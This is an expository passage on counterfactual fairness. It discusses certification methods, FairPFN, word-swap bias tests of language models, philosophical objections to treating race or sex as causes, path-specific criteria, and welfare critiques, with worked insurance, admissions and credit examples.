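A certificate for the flip test rules out deviating counterfactuals only if the protected attribute influences none of the other inputs. Kim and colleagues' description of their property as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness is accurate only in that case. The engine-only insurance program, for example, would get a perfect certificate despite its deviating counterfactuals.

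Some certifiers also let the other inputs vary slightly. Zhang and Sun compare their networks with one such method, LCIFR, which aims to guarantee the same decision for people whose other features are similar. A model with such a guarantee also passes the causal test if the permitted variation is at least as large as the protected attribute's effect on the other inputs. In the insurance model, changing gender changes engine power by 3, so the decision would have to stay the same whenever engine power changes by up to 3.

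This demand is stricter than necessary. A driver in group 1 with an engine power of 5 pays no surcharge, and would pay none in group 0 with an engine power of 2. The certificate still fails for this driver because an engine power of 8 would lead to a surcharge. If a certifier required such stability for every driver, only a program that gave everyone the same decision could pass.

An auditor could instead put the causal model in front of the network and certify the two together. The equation "engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness" is a weighted sum, like those inside a neural network, so it can be added as a first layer. FairQuant would then perform the causal test by changing gender while holding aggressiveness fixed.

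### Tabular models without a known causal model

Researchers who work with tables of personal data rarely know the causal model behind the data. FairPFN, a neural network built by Robertson and colleagues, makes predictions for such tables without requiring the user to supply a causal model. They trained it on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models, which took roughly three days on a single graphics card.

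1. A random causal model generates a table of people. The protected attribute has two values and no causes, and it may influence the features and the outcome.
2. The same model runs again with every arrow out of the protected attribute removed. This gives the outcomes that people would have had without its influence.
3. FairPFN receives part of the first table as examples and learns to predict the outcomes from the second.

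To use FairPFN on a new table, the user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute.

Testing the predictions still requires counterfactuals. Robertson and colleagues could compute them exactly for 600 artificial datasets because they had written the equations. FairPFN usually kept the average effect of the protected attribute on its predictions between −0.2 and 0.2, and the largest errors came mainly from tables with fewer than 250 people. A simpler method, which averages the predictions for both values of the attribute while holding the other features fixed, did better only on datasets where the attribute affected the outcome directly. This is expected, because holding the other features fixed does no harm if the attribute does not influence them.

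Tests on real data had to use assumed causal graphs and estimated counterfactuals. The largest difference between anyone's actual and counterfactual prediction was below 0.05 for law school admissions and below 0.2 for the Adult income data. A method designed to equalise group rates did about as badly on this measure as random predictions.

These differences are in predicted probabilities, but they also limit how many decisions can change. If a law school admitted everyone with a prediction above 0.5, only applicants with predictions between 0.45 and 0.55 could have a deviating counterfactual, so the deviation probability is at most the share of applicants in that range. Robertson and colleagues do not report that share. The average effect was below 0.01 in both datasets, but it does not limit the deviation probability in this way because positive and negative differences cancel.

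FairPFN's training also limits where it works. It behaves like an ordinary classifier when other variables cause the protected attribute, and it can handle only one protected attribute at a time. In the law school data, it removed the effect of race from its predictions, but they became more strongly correlated with sex.

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, avoid causal models by comparing each loan applicant with a real applicant from the other group. They choose the person with the same loan outcome and the most similar finances, such as income and credit score. They reject the flip test because changing someone's race but not their zip code may produce a profile that rarely occurs in the population.

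Their matches are realistic, but they are different people, and Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that they are causal counterfactuals.

### Swapping words in prompts

Researchers often test language models by changing a name, pronoun or group term in a prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and gave both versions to the language model DeepSeek-R1. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, an exact binomial interval for this share is about 13% to 17%.

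They then kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence of each question, which changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference between this rate and the rate after a gender swap was not statistically significant, so many of the changes after a swap may reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

Yang and colleagues propose that every such test also compare the swap with a paraphrase that alters about as many words, since larger edits tend to change more answers. They used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a medical benchmark whose creators had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level.

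However, gender can have an effect even when the rates of change are equal. Suppose the gender swap and paraphrasing change answers at the same rate. Every change from the swap could still mean less treatment for women, while paraphrasing moves answers in both directions. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure the direction of changes. They found a clear gender bias in a task where language models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

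Counting changed answers can also miss an effect. If a swap lowers the probability of a "yes" answer from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues found that measures based on these probabilities detected differences far more reliably than the share of changed answers did.

### What random answers do to the definition

Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If an auditor runs each version of a prompt once, with new random numbers each time, the answers may differ even when the group has no effect on the model's probabilities. If the chance of a yes is 90% for both versions, two independent runs disagree in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases.

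In part of their work, Yang and colleagues measured this randomness by running unchanged prompts repeatedly. Another option is to use the same random numbers for both versions. Suppose the chance of a yes is 90% for men and 80% for women, and the software answers yes whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below that chance.

| Random numbers | Share of changed answers |
|---|---|
| The same for both versions | 10% |
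| Drawn separately | 26% |
| Arranged to produce the most changes | 30% |

The choice of random numbers is a coupling, like the one between a person's neighbourhoods at different ages, but an auditor can inspect or set it because it is a property of software. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method for generating the text a language model would have produced under a changed condition, and applies it to bias detection. Alternatively, an auditor can compare only the chances of each answer, 90% and 80% here. This corresponds to the same-chances reading of counterfactual fairness and requires no coupling.

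### Why a swapped word is not an intervention

An intervention on a patient's gender would change everything that gender influences, including the medical history described in the prompt. A word swap is a flip test because it leaves that history unchanged.

The swap also changes more than gender. An auditor can replace pronouns, state the gender explicitly or use a different first name, but a first name may also suggest a person's age, ethnicity or social class. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that combines several changes. Different edits that express the same gender can have different effects, so "the effect of gender" on the answer is not well defined, even though each edit is.

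An auditor could run the causal test on a language model by generating the facts from a causal model and inserting them into a fixed template. If the first prompt described the driver in group 1 with an engine power of 7, the second would describe a driver in group 0 with an engine power of 4. Repeating the test with several templates would show whether the result depends on the wording.

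## Does a deviating counterfactual show that a decision is unfair?

Some legal scholars and philosophers think it makes no sense to claim that a person would have received a particular decision if they had been of another race or sex. Other critics think such claims make sense but deny that a changed decision is always unfair, or that removing every deviating counterfactual would make people better off.

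### Can race or sex change while the person stays the same?

Nobody can change a driver's race when a police officer stops the car. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, regards this as only a practical problem, which researchers know how to get around. In audit studies, they show decision-makers matched applications that differ only in a sign of race, such as a name. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats him when he looks white.

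Her own objection starts from the constructivist view of race, which she says most academics and judges claim to hold. On this view, racial categories do not reflect biological differences. Slavery, segregation and immigration law created them, and they consist of social relations and meanings. Skin colour and names are only signs of the category. If race also shapes how others interpret a person's remaining traits, two people cannot be identical in everything but race, so race is not a separate cause that a counterfactual can switch.

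Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct this objection at causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, which means that an analyst can change one causal mechanism without changing the others. In their main example, a diagram might contain an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", but Mass is a constitutive part of Catholicism, as hydrogen is of water, and not a separate effect of it. If every Catholic went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, the meaning of "Catholic" would change, although modularity implies that it would stay the same. They argue that sex as a social status also consists partly of its supposed effects, such as the expectation that men study mathematics.

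*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) also concludes that social categories often cannot be manipulated counterfactually. But it misdescribes counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same, which is the flip test. It also gets the formula wrong by conditioning on the new group on the right side, so the formula compares two different people. The objection about the nature of race does not depend on these errors.

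The objection affects some calculations more than others. Suppose that living in a certain neighbourhood partly constitutes race. The combined program Q changes the neighbourhood together with race whether the link is causal or constitutive, so the deviation probability could stay the same. The flip test and the path-specific variants hold the neighbourhood fixed, so they would change only part of race. For all of these calculations, it becomes harder to say what the background b stands for, since b is supposed to contain whatever remains of the person when race changes.

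Kohler-Hausmann instead treats discrimination as a "thick ethical concept", a term that, like "chivalry", both describes and judges an action. She defines an action as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. She accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but she attributes this to wide agreement that applicants with the same credentials should get the same treatment, not to the studies isolating the effect of race. Applying her definition requires an account of what makes up the category and a moral theory of fair decisions. She deliberately leaves both open, so an auditor cannot yet use her definition to judge a particular program.

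### Changing what the decision-maker sees

A common reply is to intervene on the decision-maker's perception of race instead of race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research on causal inference, and criticise it. For a program, the closest thing to a perception is the recorded value of g, and changing only that value is the flip test. The reply therefore gives the flip test a clear meaning, but leaves unclear what it means to say that a driver would have had a weaker engine in another group.

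Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that critics and defenders both wrongly assume that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. To study a prosecutor who reads arrest files, a researcher can compare a black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, or compare a black suspect arrested in Brownsville with a white suspect arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side. Both comparisons are well defined, because a person's race depends on actual or presumed descent and a file can pair either race with any address. Leavitt calls the two extremes the all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect. Effects between them hold some traits fixed and let others vary with race.

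The choice between the all-else-equal effect and the within-race effect can change a finding. When Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates, the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive and statistically significant.

The same two definitions give opposite verdicts on the two programs when applied to gender in the car insurance model. Each number is the surcharge rate for group 1 minus the rate for group 0.

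| | Engine-only program | Two-input program |
|---|---|---|
| Same engine powers in both groups | 0 | −0.375 |
| Each group's own engine powers | 0.375 | 0 |

For a program, the effect in the second row is the gap in recorded rates, so it is zero exactly when the program satisfies demographic parity. Both rows contain averages over different people, so neither replaces the deviation probability. Leavitt's argument shows that critics of the all-else-equal comparison can still use causal methods, but it defines effects on a decision-maker and does not explain claims about a single applicant's counterfactual life.

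### Treating race as a summary of other facts

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed and still treat it as a cause. They compare race to colour. If a bird is trained to peck at anything red, an object's colour affects whether the bird pecks, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade. That is a problem only if "red" and "crimson" appear as separate causes in one diagram. Mossé and colleagues therefore use two models, a detailed one with facts such as ancestry, appearance, name and education, and a coarser one with race. A rule, which they call an alignment, states which combinations of detailed facts count as which race.

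Changing someone's race then means changing the detailed facts until the rule assigns another race. There are many ways to do this, and the effect of race is well defined only if they all lead to the same or nearly the same outcome. This condition is hard to meet. If a lender uses zip codes, changing an applicant's name and appearance may not affect the decision, while changing the neighbourhood too may reverse it. The analyst would then have to say which of these counts as a change of race. Mossé and colleagues concede that such choices require moral judgement. They think the benefit of their method is that the choices are written down, so others can challenge them.

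Silva is more dismissive of the constitutive objection and calls it an "old favorite zombie". Race has many aspects, and no obvious intervention controls them all, but Silva argues that some meaningful aspect of race could still be a cause. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that race has effects, but it leaves open which aspects an analyst should change together.

### Changing the past instead of the attribute

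In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep each person's race or sex as it is instead of switching it, and ask what different background variables would explain a different decision. Such a counterfactual is called backtracking because it leaves the causal equations alone and traces the changed decision back to changes in those variables.

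In the insurance model, an analyst could ask how low a driver's aggressiveness would have to be to avoid the engine-only program's surcharge. It would have to be below about 0.32 for a driver in group 1, but only below about 0.70 for a driver in group 0. The comparison shows that drivers in group 1 have to meet a stricter threshold, and it doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's gender.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formally defines these counterfactuals and suggests applying them to fairness, because scholars dispute whether race and gender are causes. It also shows that backtracking cannot reveal causal structure. The method still needs a causal model, and it measures how much more one group must do to get the same result, whereas the deviation probability measures how many people would get a different result.

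### Which causal paths are acceptable?

Even a critic who accepts the counterfactual may think some influences of a protected attribute are legitimate. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Within departments the gap vanished, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Statisticians call such a reversal or disappearance Simpson's paradox.

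A small invented model reproduces the overall rates. One department accepts the best 60% of its applicants and the other the best 20%, whatever their sex. Of the men, 60% apply to the easier department, compared with 37.5% of the women. The acceptance rates are then

men: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

women: 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.35.

If the analyst holds each applicant's choice of department fixed, nobody has a deviating counterfactual. If the choice may change with sex, at least 22.5% of applicants would have applied to the other department. Suppose the share is exactly 22.5%, and that each applicant's ability is unrelated to the choice and stays the same in the counterfactual. For 40% of these applicants, ability lies between the two departments' standards, so the decision changes too. The deviation probability is therefore 0.225 × 0.4 = 0.09.

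Both 0 and 0.09 are correct answers to different questions. Teuber and Beckert note that people often regard the choice of course as free, which favours 0. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, however, that the link between men and mathematics is part of what makes sex discrimination a problem, so an analyst should not set it aside as an innocent preference. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in this example, if no hidden factor influences both sex and admission, full counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The gap between 44% and 35% would then show a violation, whatever the figures for individual departments. Anyone who thinks the department figures show that the university acted fairly would have to reject the full criterion here and use a path-specific one.

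A direct path can also be acceptable when an indirect one is objectionable. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes an admissions committee that considers race directly, as in affirmative action, but wants to block race's influence through culturally biased tests. Another committee might accept the influence of race through actual preparation for college but reject its influence through access to test coaching. Both influences can reach the committee through the same test score.

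A path-specific method keeps "only those effects carried along paths deemed 'fair'" (Phenomenal World, 2019). It takes the judgement about which paths are fair as an input. Silva similarly calls the choice of protected attributes a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

Whether a deviating counterfactual shows that a decision is unfair is partly a legal question. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that the ban on sex discrimination in employment includes a but-for test, which changes one thing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes. For a program, this closely resembles the flip test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the statute also covers cases in which sex was only one of several motivating factors. Where the law doesn't specify which paths are acceptable, the institution that makes the decisions has to choose them and defend its choice to the people affected.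 A programmer who leaves a variable fixed by default also makes this choice, but without disclosing it.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent, with one theorem for each direction. If they are right, auditors could compare approval rates without using a causal model.

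Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute.

1. By counterfactual fairness, people in group g with any given features have the same chance of a yes in g as they would have in g′.
2. Averaging over all features, the approval rate of group g equals the rate that its members would have in g′.
3. Because the background has the same distribution in both groups, the members of g would have the same approval rate in g′ as the people who actually belong to g′.
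4. The two groups' actual approval rates are therefore equal.

Silva accepts this result under the independence assumption, and Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for parity in their supplement. Silva disagrees with Rosenblatt and Witter about how often the assumption holds. They defend it partly on moral grounds. They see background variables as what a person can control, and think a person's worthiness in that sense should not depend on race. Silva sees it as a factual question whether a common cause links the background variables to the protected attribute. If one does, step 3 fails. He adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to parity.

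The other theorem starts with any predictor that satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter treat its output as the estimated background variable and define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. Since the protected attribute does not influence background variables, the new predictor is counterfactually fair, and it gives everyone the same decision as the old one.

An audit that uses Rosenblatt and Witter's construction can miss that a decision depends on gender. With a threshold of 5, Teuber and Beckert's credit program for small and large loans satisfies parity but grants gender 0 only amounts up to 5 and the other gender only larger ones. In the construction, an applicant of gender 0 who got a loan of 3 would also have got a loan as a member of the other gender. But if gender does not affect how much people ask for, that applicant would still have asked for 3 and been refused.

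Rosenblatt and Witter show that for any parity predictor, there is some causal model under which it is fair. They acknowledge that it can be unfair under a model that someone else has specified, a result they credit to Nilforoshan and colleagues. Silva asks a different question, whether the predictor is fair under the model that describes the world, and calls it reification to treat a mathematical construct as a real cause.

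Records alone may not be enough to choose between the models. One could complete Rosenblatt and Witter's model of the credit program by assuming that everyone who asks for an amount from 1 to 5 would ask for 5 more if they were of the other gender, and that everyone else would ask for 5 less. This coupling fits the records perfectly, and we can tell that it is absurd only from knowing how people borrow. An auditor needs that knowledge, so Silva's question is the relevant one for an audit.

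Rosenblatt and Witter also report experiments in which two simple algorithms beat three methods attributed to Kusner and colleagues on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of the simple algorithms standardises scores within each group, as Silva's counterexample does, so its counterfactual fairness also depends on the correlation between a person's scores in two groups, which cannot be measured. Silva also objects that the experiments misrepresent the simplest of the original methods. That method uses only features that the protected attribute does not influence, but Rosenblatt and Witter gave it every unprotected feature because they found almost no features that met this condition.

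### What a single number hides

Fairness spread ignores group sizes by design and never falls when groups are added, so a rule for a very small group can raise it sharply.

Suppose credit scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100 in every group. A lender requires a score of 50 from group 1 and 52 from group 2, two groups of about equal size. It then adds a separate rule for a third group that contains one applicant in a thousand.

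| Score required from the third group | Fairness spread | Refused, but approved in some other group | Approved, but refused in some other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third group | 0.02 | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 0.40 | 1% | 39% |
| 12 | 0.40 | 39% | 1% |

The spread is the same with a requirement of 90 as with a requirement of 12, but the share of applicants harmed is very different. With a requirement of 90, almost everyone with a deviating counterfactual benefits from not belonging to the tiny third group. The new rule harms only 0.04% of applicants, although it determines whether 40% of the third group get a loan. With a requirement of 12, nearly four in ten applicants lose a loan that the privileged few would have received.

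The number of groups also grows quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and ten age bands make 100 groups, and one unusual rule for one of them can dominate the result. The auditor can avoid this problem with a table that shows, for each pair of groups, the share of people who would gain from the change and the share who would lose. But the table still gives all reversals equal weight, so it does not distinguish a policy that excludes a disadvantaged group from one that tries to make up for past exclusion.

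### Can causal fairness leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that pursuing causal fairness can defeat the goals that motivate it. Their example is a college that knows only applicants' race and test scores, and wants both more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group. They prove that this college must admit every applicant with the same probability to satisfy counterfactual fairness exactly.

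1. Let m be the highest admission probability that any applicant has.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires that this applicant would, on average, have the same probability m as a member of the other group.
3. No probability exceeds m, so the average can be m only if every score that the applicant might have had in the other group also gives m.
4. If every score was possible, all members of the other group have probability m.
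5. Everyone in the first group would therefore have probability m in the other group, and by fairness must have it in their own.

The college has to hold a lottery. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race did not influence age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

A small example shows the drawback. Suppose there are 50 places and 100 applicants, 50 from each group. Thirty applicants in group 0 and 20 in group 1 have high scores. High scorers graduate with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3.

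| | Admitted from group 1 | Expected graduates | Low scorers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 24 high scorers from group 0, and 20 high and 6 low scorers from group 1 | 26 | 41.4 | 6 |

The second policy produces more graduates and a more diverse class than the lottery, so anyone who values both prefers it. Economists say that it strongly Pareto dominates the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100,000 applicants. They also prove that, for almost every distribution of features and counterfactuals that meets their technical conditions, every policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is dominated in this way.

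"Everyone" in this argument means all decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, and who differ only in how much weight they give diversity. It excludes the applicants. Low scorers would have reason to prefer the lottery, which admits 19 more of them in the example. It also excludes anyone who thinks equal treatment matters for its own sake.

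The results also depend on the coupling. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that the lottery result fails if changing race shifts every applicant's score by the same constant c. The college can then use test scores and set the two groups' cut-offs c points apart. The general theorem does not apply to this case, because it assumes that people with the same actual score could have had different scores in the other group. The insurance model has such a constant shift, so its two-input program can use engine power and still be fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, since race probably affects test scores differently for different people. That is plausible, but no experiment can check this assumption, and the dispute over welfare depends partly on it.

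In a further reply, Silva recommends counterfactual fairness for predictions, such as a first-year grade, and lets a college add other aims when it makes decisions, such as a minimum intake from some background. The college need not hold a lottery, but its final decisions may then have deviating counterfactuals, so it could no longer claim that its admissions policy as a whole is counterfactually fair.

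Silva also considers whether fair predictions may harm the people they are meant to help. He discusses two applicants with the same test score, one of whom has a disability that limits study time. If nobody would score lower without the disability, the disabled applicant would have scored at least as well without it, and the other applicant would have scored no better with it. A predictor that adds up each person's scores under both conditions therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high. But the disability will still limit study time after admission, so the student may be less likely to graduate. Silva argues that institutions should share this risk, for instance through public funds for borrowers who face prejudice or easier transfers between degree programmes. Such measures would change the graduation and repayment rates that the welfare calculation takes as given. Without them,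 fair predictions may still harm the people they are meant to help.

### A proof is not a seal of approval

The engine-only program shows why Teuber and Beckert warn against using a proof as a "seal". An insurer could truthfully advertise a mathematical proof that gender never influences the program's output for a given engine power. Under Teuber and Beckert's causal model, 37.5% of drivers would still pay a different premium if their gender were different.

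If the insurer published its assumptions with the proof, as Teuber and Beckert recommend, experts from other fields could check them. Kasirzadeh and Smart, who are far more sceptical of counterfactuals, also ask developers to state their choices and value judgements openly. For a deviation probability, the published assumptions would have to include the groups, the causal equations, the coupling, any inputs held fixed and why they are fixed. Publication also lets readers find plain errors, such as the false lemma that Teuber and Beckert withdrew after Favier sent them a counterexample.
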